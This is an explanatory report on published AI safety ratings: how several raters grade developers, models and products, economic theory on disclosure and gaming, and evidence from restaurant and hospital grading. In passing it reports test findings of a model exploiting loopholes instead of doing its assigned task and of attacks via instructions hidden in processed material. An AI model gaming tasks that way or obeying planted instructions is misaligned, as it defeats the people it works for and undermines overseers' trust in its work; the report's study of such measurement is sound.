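# Effects of Published Safety Ratings on AI Developers' Products and Buyers' Choices

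## Who rates AI safety, what they rate, and how

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or risk level that compares AI companies, models or products on safety. Nonprofits, a university group, an industry consortium and at least one start-up publish these ratings, and AI developers assign danger levels to their own models. The outside raters hope developers will improve their products to earn better ratings and buyers will use them to choose safer products.

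Safety ratings are familiar from restaurant hygiene and car crash tests but are recent in AI. Common Sense Media (2023), a US nonprofit that reviews entertainment and technology for parents, launched what it called the first AI ratings system in November 2023, with reviews of ten products. Its founder, James Steyer, compared the ratings to a nutrition label. Developers publish little that buyers could use instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the makers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, and that transparency about these models declined in 2025.

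### What the ratings grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives nine developers letter grades for their overall safety practices in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 51%.

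SaferAI's scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A developer with strong internal practice scores badly if its documents are thin, and one that ignores its own promises can still score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety document that its framework had led readers to expect. Rankings also depend on what the rater assesses. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made firmer commitments, while FLI, which assesses much more than frameworks, placed Google DeepMind higher.

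A product rating assesses how safe one product is for a particular group of users. Common Sense Media rates chatbots and other AI tools for children and teenagers. Its testers look at features, default settings and design as well as the underlying model, so two apps built on the same model can earn different ratings.

Benchmark scores come from giving a model a fixed set of test prompts and counting the bad answers. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs a benchmark called AILuminate that covers twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. It has 24,000 prompts per language, and MLCommons keeps half of them private for the official test. Software classifies each answer as acceptable or as a violation, and the system receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades are relative to a reference built from two small, freely downloadable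 models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, so the grade doesn't show how safe the reference itself is. Each test is also a single question and answer, so the benchmark misses harms that build up over a long conversation.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for models from late 2024, in which Mistral Large earned "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output. Each grade applies to the whole system tested, so a customer who buys the model without the filter gets a less safe product.

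Stanford researchers built a similar measure, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from five existing benchmarks. They used two AI models to judge most of the answers and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each of 24 models. They warned that the score could not certify a model as safe. When they ran an automated attack on nine of the models, scores on one benchmark fell by 26% on average. Another of the five is saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to separate them, according to Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *SimpleSafetyTests*, which lists 81 models.

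The newest rating of this type is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, many of them for AI systems that act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results showing that a company's name poorly predicts how its model will do on a particular test. Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, and attackers succeeded about 2% of the time. But in 63% of scenarios, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes instead of doing the assigned task, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

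A capability level differs from all of these because the developer assigns it to its own model, under its safety framework, to indicate how dangerous the model is. Stelling and colleagues describe the logic as a pair of thresholds: if tests show a model has reached a given level of risk, the developer must have safeguards of a given strength in place or pause. A higher level is a warning, and it can determine whether the developer releases the model to the public or only to approved users.

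### How FLI arrives at a letter

For the summer 2026 edition, FLI chose companies mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Typical indicators are whether outside experts test a model before release and whether the company publishes a policy that protects whistleblowers.

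Most of the evidence was public: company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. To fill gaps, FLI emailed the companies a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing and external testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside reviewers, six of them academics and one the founder of a youth advocacy group, read the evidence and graded the domains that matched their expertise. They graded companies against a fixed performance standard rather than ranking them against each other. FLI set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade for current harms mostly on lawsuits over users' deaths and another mostly on benchmark scores. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

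FLI assigns each letter grade a number, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score and converts that back to a letter. The conversion can make small differences look large. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 required for a C+, so the scorecard shows a C, although a line elsewhere in the same document shows a C+.

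The six domains count equally, so an indicator counts for less in a domain that has more of them. If reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain equally, one in a domain of four carries about a twenty-fourth of the overall grade, and one in information sharing about a sixtieth. Only the current-harms domain concerns how models and products have performed in the world. The other five-sixths of the grade reflect testing, policies, research, company structure and disclosure. A company's grade can therefore rise or fall while the products its customers use stay the same, for example because answering FLI's survey is one of the indicators. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, similarly treats the grades as more useful to buyers for judging how a supplier runs itself than for ranking products.

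FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot tell weak safety work from weak disclosure. Its Index takes its framework indicators and part of its evidence from SaferAI, and it counts HELM Safety results under current harms. Agreement among these ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate investigations would be.

### How Common Sense Media arrives at a risk level

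Common Sense Media's testers first ask the product's maker for information, and they continue whether or not the maker replies. The organization's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the next steps. The testers list the product's features and write a test plan that draws on expert advice, existing benchmarks and real conversations between children. They then use the product while posing as teenagers, some curious, some vulnerable and some provocative. Where they can, they use accounts registered to a child or teenager, with the protections for that age switched on. They hold both long and short conversations, and often repeat a prompt because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

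The testers judge products against eight principles: AI should keep kids and teens safe, be effective, prioritize fairness, put people first, support human connection, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. They give special attention to the organisation's "Red Line" harms, where one failure can do extreme and often irreversible damage. The current list covers suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of beliefs that reflect impaired reality. For these harms, a product must currently recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

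The testers give each principle one of five risk levels: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable. They set the overall level by combining how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, each rated on a five-step scale. A harm with negligible consequences never raises a product's overall level above Low, even if the testers expect it to happen. A harm with considerable consequences, the middle step, counts as Low when it is unlikely and as High once it is probable. A severe harm counts as High when it is unlikely and as Unacceptable at any greater likelihood.

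The testers also consider how many young people use the product and whether a family can turn off a risky feature. They use their judgment to set the final level, so careful people could disagree about a product near the boundary between two levels.

Common Sense Media deliberately does not average its ratings on the eight principles, because strength in one area would then make up for a life-threatening failure in another. FLI does combine grades across areas. Anthropic's overall C+ reflects both a D+ for existential safety and a B+ for information sharing, and a company in that position can raise its overall grade by improving wherever that is easiest. If Common Sense Media has marked a chatbot down for a severe harm, its maker has to deal with that harm to raise the rating.

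### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no money from large technology companies, companies trying to build human-level AI, or governments, so its Index does not depend on funding from the companies it covers. According to FLI's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million on all its activities in 2025, drawing largely on a 2021 gift from the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin. Some of the Index's indicators do reflect FLI's own policy positions. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

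Common Sense Media takes money from companies whose products it rates. In May 2026 it moved its AI testing into a new Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists (Common Sense Media, 2026). The Institute says it is solely responsible for its standards and evaluations and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on its board of advisors. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, put the budget at $20 million a year and asked Bruce Reed, the organisation's head of AI, about the conflict of interest. Reed answered that the companies have no say in the tests or the results, and pointed to critical assessments of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Those assessments came out before the Institute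 opened, so they are evidence of the organisation's past habits but cannot show how it will behave with the new money. Google, Meta and xAI, whose chatbots compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, were not among the funders named at the launch.

The other raters also have ties. SaferAI gets money from institutional and private funders in the AI safety field but has not published a full list, according to Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's scoring. TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that staff from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are in the working group that developed AILuminate. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, though it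 developed twelve new benchmarks with NVIDIA.

### How a rating could change a product

The most obvious way for a bad rating to change a product is through lost sales. If parents, companies or schools abandon the product, its maker has a reason to fix it. Reed told Hendrix that car makers learned from decades of crash tests that safety helped to sell cars. Reed hopes for the same in AI. Purchasing rules could make this pressure much stronger. A school district that buys only products above a certain rating decides for thousands of users, including those who would never have looked up the rating.

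A developer may also respond to a rating even if it loses no customers. A failing grade in the press may embarrass executives. Stelling and colleagues expect reputation to matter most where it affects relations with regulators or hiring, since sought-after engineers can choose where they work. Investors may take a low score as a sign of future lawsuits, and firms that build on a rated model may worry about inheriting its liabilities. Regulators can use ratings to find companies that break their own rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for those that violate their own, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

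A developer may sometimes learn from a rating. SaferAI attached suggestions for improvement to every score it gave. Common Sense Media shows its findings to the developer before publishing them, and it plans to release tests that developers can run themselves. This help could also lead developers to tune to the test, which means improving what a rating measures without improving safety. Common Sense Media warns that a company can raise a benchmark score and leave the underlying harm in place. MLCommons guards against this by giving no tested model advance access to the official prompts or to the software that judges the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

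### What counts as an effect

A rating has an effect when something changes that would not have changed without it. Suppose a company adds parental controls to its chatbot two months after a "High Risk" rating. If its engineers had already scheduled the controls for that month, the rating did not cause the change. If they had scheduled the controls for the following year, the rating may have brought them forward, which is a real but smaller effect. If a bereaved family sued the company in the same period, the lawsuit is a confounder, another cause that could explain the change.

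The effect of safety ratings is often hard to separate from other pressures on developers. FLI found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but it also noted that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. The grades and the laws were both pushing the companies toward fuller frameworks at the same time.

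The usual way to test whether a rating changed companies' behavior is to compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but FLI's AI Safety Index covers most of the leading developers and leaves few for comparison. The remaining evidence is weaker. A rating is more likely to have caused a change if the change addresses a specific complaint by the rater, if people inside the company give the rating as their reason, or if a rival that faced the same law but had a better rating did not change its product. A higher grade proves little by itself because FLI also changes how it grades. In 2026, it added two indicators and a new reviewer.

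Some effects of ratings are easy to miss. If a company fixes a product after seeing the findings but before publication, a comparison starting on the publication date will show no change. A rating may also stop a company from weakening a safeguard, which leaves no visible change. And if a rating leads parents to move their children to a safer chatbot, those children face less risk even though neither developer has changed anything.

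## What economic theory predicts when a rating is published

Economists studied published quality ratings decades before anyone rated AI. Their theories give reasons to expect some responses to AI ratings and not others, but they cannot show whether those ratings have changed anything. One influential argument implies that outside raters are unnecessary, because sellers would reveal their products' quality without them.

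### Why every seller might disclose

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out an argument that economists call unravelling. Suppose four developers sell chatbots that a fully informed buyer would value at $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month, depending on how safe they are. If no developer publishes anything, the buyer cannot tell the chatbots apart and will pay only the average, $25. The maker of the $40 chatbot loses $15 by staying silent, so it publishes proof of its safety. The other three are now worth $20 on average, so the maker of the $30 chatbot publishes too. That lowers the average to $15, which gives the maker of the $20 chatbot a reason to publish. The maker of the $10 chatbot gains nothing by publishing, but the buyer can now identify its product as the least safe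 because it is the only one without published proof.

Grossman showed that even a seller with no competitors can be led to reveal everything about a product's quality. In his example, a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. When the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very bad, the salesman's best policy is to reveal everything.

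Some of the argument's assumptions must fail in the AI market, because several companies ignored FLI's survey and the makers of the most advanced models became less open in 2025. If buyers and developers behaved as the argument predicts, a safety rating would add nothing to what buyers already knew.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling. One is that quality lies on a single scale. Three are that sellers know their own quality, can disclose it at no cost and do not act strategically against one another. The other four are that buyers are alike, will pay for any improvement, know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion when a seller does not disclose its quality.

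Disclosure costs AI developers money because safety testing takes staff, computing power and often outside experts. Suppose that publishing proof costs each of the four chatbot makers the equivalent of $8 a month per customer. The makers of the $40 and $30 products still publish. The maker of the $20 product would keep only $12 if it published, but it gets $15 if it stays silent along with the maker of the worst product. Dranove and Jin report that, in general, only sellers above some level of quality disclose when disclosure is costly. Silence then no longer identifies the worst product, because mediocre sellers are silent too. Disclosure can also bring legal risk, because each promise a developer adds to its safety framework is another rule it can break under California's SB 53.

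Buyers must also be able to check what a seller discloses and, in Milgrom's model, to notice when something is missing. Even FLI often cannot do this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one whose tests were inconclusive, so buyers think somewhat better of the product than they should. AI developers could easily do the same, because test results vary from one run to the next. Developers may not know how safe their own models are, and a duty to publish every result could discourage them from finding out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose what it found.

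Grossman proposed that a warranty could reveal quality, as disclosure does, when buyers cannot verify it before they pay. The seller promises compensation for an event that both sides can observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers take anything less than full cover as a sign of low quality. An AI developer could in principle promise to pay for specified harms. But Grossman's basic model assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, and chatbot users can raise it by deliberately getting around the safeguards. It is also hard to prove that months of conversation with a chatbot caused a particular harm.

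Inattentive buyers weaken the argument further. Some ignore or misunderstand the available information, and others assume that a seller who says nothing is about average. Milgrom also found that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favorable ones. If customers will read only three of a developer's forty safety results, the developer can publish the best three without lying. Grossman noted that some products can go wrong in so many ways that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. A parent who has never considered that harm can build up over a long conversation will infer nothing from a developer's silence about it. An outside rater can help such buyers just by choosing the questions.

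Buyers also disagree about what makes an AI product good, and they disagree more deeply than raters such as SaferAI and FLI, which ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. A filter that reassures a parent may get in a novelist's way. Since some customers regard stronger safeguards as a defect, a developer cannot be sure that proving it has them will raise sales.

Market structure can also discourage companies from disclosing safety information. If buyers overestimate the safety of a whole industry, its members may all prefer not to raise the subject. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers may feel similarly when the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index is a C+. In a market with only a few sellers, revealing whose product is better can also start a price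 war that costs the sellers more than staying silent would.

When a rating is published without the developer's consent, the developer can no longer withhold that information from buyers who see it. The rating should have the most effect where it contradicts what those buyers already believed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can lead a seller to reveal less, and the audience can end up worse off. For example, a developer might stop publishing its own tests once a rater tests for roughly the same things. Developers can also choose which ratings to advertise. Dranove and Jin describe research in which this selection makes the advertised ratings too favorable overall, even though each rater is accurate.

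### How a rating redirects effort

A developer that wants a better rating has to decide what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the model shows that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

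In a simple version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for an extra unit of measured effort is:

reward = B₁ − (B₂ × d)

Suppose an employer can measure and reward one task but not another. An hour on the measured task is worth $100 to the employer, an hour on the unmeasured task is worth $80, and each measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. The best reward for the measured task is $60 an hour, which is its $100 value minus the $40 of unmeasured work lost. If an unmeasured hour is worth $200, the loss is $100 and the best reward is zero. But practice at one task sometimes makes the other easier. If measured work increases unmeasured work for this reason, the employer should pay more than $100 an hour.

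For a safety rating, the measured task might be training a model to refuse dangerous requests made in a single question, which AILuminate tests, and the unmeasured task might be catching harm that develops over weeks of use. If one small team does both, a prominent score for the first will draw its time away from the second. But if the company hires a permanent testing team to raise the score, that team may get better at both. Theory alone can't determine which outcome is more common among AI developers, though economists have found a harmful shift from unmeasured to measured tasks after nursing homes were rated.

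An employer can reduce a bonus that distorts effort, but a rater cannot control how strongly customers and journalists react to a grade. It can only change what it measures or how it combines the results. Common Sense Media's refusal to average its ratings is a partial remedy, but it does not address harms that the testers never look for.

Raters also have to choose between grading what a company does and grading the results. Hui, Jin and Liu describe this trade-off for eBay's top-seller badge in *Designing Quality Certificates*. Buyers care about results, but results depend partly on luck, and a seller may put in less effort if it could lose the badge through bad luck. Sellers have more control over inputs such as fast shipping. FLI's company grades rely heavily on inputs, so a developer can count on credit for its safety work even if that work doesn't make its products safer.

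### Why scores gather at a pass mark

A pass mark, such as Common Sense Media's 95% requirement for recognizing users in crisis, gives a developer a strong reason to reach it and little reason to exceed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra percentage point costs a developer $100,000 and that passing brings in $500,000 of business. A developer at 91% will spend $400,000 to reach 95% and then stop. One at 88% won't try, because passing would cost $700,000. One at 98% earns nothing from its last three points and may let them slip if they are expensive to maintain. As a result, scores cluster at the pass mark and few remain just below it. Because a chatbot's results vary from one test to the next, cautious developers would aim slightly higher than 95%.

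Milgrom gives the example of a salesman who says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard. A skeptical buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. A pass mark can still prevent a great deal of harm if many failing products can be improved enough to pass. It has the least effect on the products furthest below it, which may be the most dangerous, unless buyers or regulators reject anything that fails.

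A rating with several grades replaces one large jump in reward with several smaller ones. Publishing the exact score can remove the jumps if buyers pay attention to it, but many will remember only the letter. OpenAI, which narrowly missed a C+ in the AI Safety Index, had more to gain from a few hundredths of a point than a company in the middle of a grade.

### Why a developer might sell separate versions

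A developer that changes its only product to satisfy a rater may annoy customers who liked the product as it was. It can avoid this by product splitting, which means selling different groups versions with different safeguards or access rules.

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gives the standard economic account of product ranges. In its model, a seller knows how many buyers care a lot about quality and how many care less, but cannot tell which are which, so it offers several versions and lets buyers choose. Suppose keen buyers value each unit of quality at $2 and casual buyers at $1, and the seller offers a full product with 10 units and a basic one with 6. Casual buyers will pay $6 for the basic version. Keen buyers value that version at $12, so they would gain $6 by buying it. To keep them from choosing it, the seller can charge at most $14 for the full product, even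 though they value it at $20. If the seller cuts the basic version to 4 units, it earns $2 less from each casual buyer but can charge each keen buyer $2 more. The seller therefore profits from making the basic version worse if there are enough keen buyers.

A software developer pays to build the best version, then copies and degrades it at almost no cost, as Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024) point out in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*. In Mussa and Rosen's model, by contrast, a lower-quality item is cheaper to make. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argued that manufacturers may deliberately damage some of their goods so they can charge different prices. This can benefit some people without hurting anyone, for instance if the damaged version reaches buyers who would otherwise have gone without.

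McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, describes a DVD player that Sharp sold in two versions, one with a control hidden. But McAfee proved that a damaged version is unprofitable if every buyer values it at the same fraction of what the full product is worth to them. A seller would do better to remove something that its best customers need and others hardly miss. For an AI developer, this might be an advanced ability to find flaws in software, which security companies would pay for and most people would never use.

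Splitting a product by safety differs from splitting it by price because a parent may prefer the version with stronger filters, so the developer need not charge less for it. The developer gains by keeping customers who want different safeguards. It also cannot rely on buyers to choose the version meant for them, since a 15-year-old who wants the adult version will claim to be 18 if nobody checks. Age checks may therefore cost more than the filters, and they may create legal duties because the developer then knows which users are children. Google could face similar legal costs over Search in schools.

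### When splitting pays: an invented example

A hypothetical developer has 900 adult users and 100 users under 18, each worth $20 a year, for a total of $20,000. A rater then gives its product a poor rating for young people.

If the developer does nothing, 60 minors and 18 adults leave, so it loses 78 × $20 = $1,560 and keeps $18,440. If it restricts the product for everyone, all the minors stay but 90 adults leave, and it keeps $18,200. If it splits the product, everyone stays and it keeps $20,000 minus the cost of splitting. Splitting is therefore the best option if it costs less than the $1,560 a year the developer would lose by doing nothing.

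The result depends on how people react to the rating and to the restrictions. The table changes one reaction at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| What changes | Revenue from doing nothing | Revenue from restricting everyone | Splitting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $18,440 | $18,200 | $1,560 |
| Only 7 users leave over the rating | $19,860 | $18,200 | $140 |
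| All 100 minors and 50 adults leave over the rating | $17,000 | $18,200 | $1,800 |
| Only 30 adults leave over restrictions | $18,440 | $19,400 | $600 |
| 20 minors also leave if the developer restricts their version | $18,440 | $17,800 | $1,160 |
| Age checks put 90 adults in the restricted version, and 9 leave | $18,440 | $18,200 | $1,380 |

The case with seven departures may be more realistic than the original one. Dranove and Jin report an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees and other federal annuitants to change their health plans, and 0.7% of this developer's 1,000 users is seven people. If only seven users left, the developer would split only if doing so cost less than $140.

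When customers respond more strongly to a rating, the developer is more likely to act, but it may not split the product. If splitting costs $2,000, the developer in the original example does nothing. If all the minors and 50 adults would leave, it still doesn't split the product but restricts it for everyone, because that costs only $1,800. So a developer may decline to split either because few customers reacted to the rating or because adults did not much mind the restrictions.

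If the main cost of splitting is building the system once, large developers should split more readily than small ones. In the original example, doing nothing costs $1,560 a year for every 1,000 users, so a system that costs $5,000 a year pays for itself above about 3,200 users. Large developers would not have this advantage with checks that cost a fixed amount per user.

These calculations leave out harm to users. In the original example, if splitting is too expensive, the developer earns most by doing nothing, and 40 minors keep using a product that the rater considers unsafe for them. The developer counts this harm only if it leads to lost customers, lawsuits, fines or damage to something else the company values.

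### Which buyers should respond

Suppose a rating raises a buyer's estimate of the yearly chance of harm from a product by p, and that harm would cost the buyer H. The buyer has a reason to switch if p × H, the harm they expect to avoid each year, is greater than the cost of switching divided by the number of years they expect to benefit.

For a typical consumer, this calculation will often favor staying. If a bad rating suggests an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $50,000 loss, avoiding that risk is worth $5 a year. Many people would want more than $5 to spend an hour moving their saved conversations to another chatbot. Research on health-plan ratings found that they were worth about $160 a year to each person who changed plans because of them, but $1.11 when averaged over everyone. It also found that people choosing a plan for the first time responded more to the ratings. AI ratings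 should likewise influence people choosing their first chatbot more than they influence established users.

Parents have more at stake, but they do not always choose the product. A teenager may open an account without asking and consider the safer product worse. Ratings should affect choices most where a parent controls the device or account. A simple overall risk level will probably influence more parents than detailed findings, since General Motors employees responded to overall health plan scores but not to the specific measures.

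Enterprise buyers, the companies that buy AI for their staff or build it into their own products, have better reasons to pay attention to ratings. One person can read the rating on behalf of thousands of users, and a failure may lead to lawsuits or lost customers. If a poor rating implies an extra 1% chance each year of a $5 million loss, avoiding that risk is worth $50,000 a year. A company that would have to spend $200,000 rebuilding its software around another model may stay with its current one for now. When its contract ends or it starts a new project, switching might cost only $20,000, and the company could then switch because of the same rating. A study that counts the customers who leave in the month after a rating would miss these later switches.

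Ratings should have more influence when buyers know little about a developer. Large companies can run their own tests, and a rating that agrees with those tests gives them no reason to change supplier. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay's badge for top sellers raised demand more for sellers with short records, and in categories where few others had the badge. By analogy, a good safety rating should help a new AI company more than a famous one, and it should help more when few competitors have one.

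Consumers and companies have less reason to respond to a rating when the harm it covers would fall on someone else. A company whose chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice may have to compensate them. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Self-interested buyers should therefore care more about product ratings that cover harm to their own users than about the parts of a company grade that cover catastrophic risk. Regulators, employees, investors, and buyers who also care about the public are more likely to press developers to improve those parts.

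## What ratings did in restaurants, hospitals, food and cars

Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media hopes that ratings will do for AI what crash tests did for cars. Researchers have measured the effects of ratings on cars, restaurants, hospitals and packaged food. Sellers in all four industries responded to the ratings, but not always in ways that made people safer.

### Restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant below 70 received a card showing its score.

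Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined Los Angeles County's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax data on 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants received a hygiene grade card months before others, and Jin and Leslie could compare their revenue with that of restaurants still waiting. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Once a restaurant had to display its card, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, while a B raised it by 0.7% and a C lowered it by 1%.

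Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, when restaurants were required to display their cards. This estimate is less certain than the one for revenue, because every restaurant inspected after January 1998 received a card, leaving none for comparison. The county also changed its scoring rules in July 1997 and again in March 1998. The first change alone raised the average score by about eight points, nearly twice the estimated effect of the cards.

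Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could hide a bad grade. Their scores still rose by 3.25 points. This fits the theory that sellers will disclose without being forced to, but the owners may have been preparing for compulsory display. Diners did not punish restaurants that hid their grade cards. Where display was voluntary, Jin and Leslie could not detect a difference in revenue between restaurants with an A, a B or a C. They suggest that diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet. A parent who finds no rating for a chatbot could likewise wrongly assume that it has not been rated yet.

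After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. This could have been because owners had no reason to aim higher, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The higher scores therefore did not prove that kitchens were cleaner. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Daniel Ho concluded that disagreement among inspectors also made New York's grades unreliable.

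Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether the food had become safer. They compared admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut foodborne admissions by 20%. The result became the best-known evidence that a simple public grade can protect people. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

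Ho and colleagues had planned to count hospital admissions in a randomized trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, but the numbers varied too much from year to year to reveal even a 20% effect. They wondered why an effect had been detectable in Los Angeles, so they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories. The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and apparently came mainly from contaminated eggs at one large ranch. Cases were already falling when restaurant grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

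Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if they had also introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the method still produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with these counties and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, their estimate of the effect of compulsory grades was zero. The margin of error was roughly 20% in either direction, so the grades may have helped somewhat or done nothing.

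In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. But they also reported that the fall was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They thereby conceded the most important point, because the southern counties shared the outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners cared about the grades still stands.

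How a grade reaches the customer also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor scores gave diners no new facts about hygiene but was harder to overlook. It brought a further 9% fall, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

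### Hospitals

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. Death rates among bypass patients in New York then fell, and several researchers credited the publication of the rates.

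In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected another explanation. Surgeons know more about their patients than a state's statisticians do, so they can improve their figures by declining patients who are sicker than they look on paper. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

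Dranove and colleagues used records from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, to follow two groups of patients from 1987 to 1994. One group had bypass surgery, which is usually planned, so surgeons could choose whom to treat. The other group was admitted with heart attacks, which are emergencies and give hospitals little choice. The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the previous year, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

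After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 4% to 5% less ill by this measure than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such change. They became more likely to receive a bypass, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker heart attack patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon.

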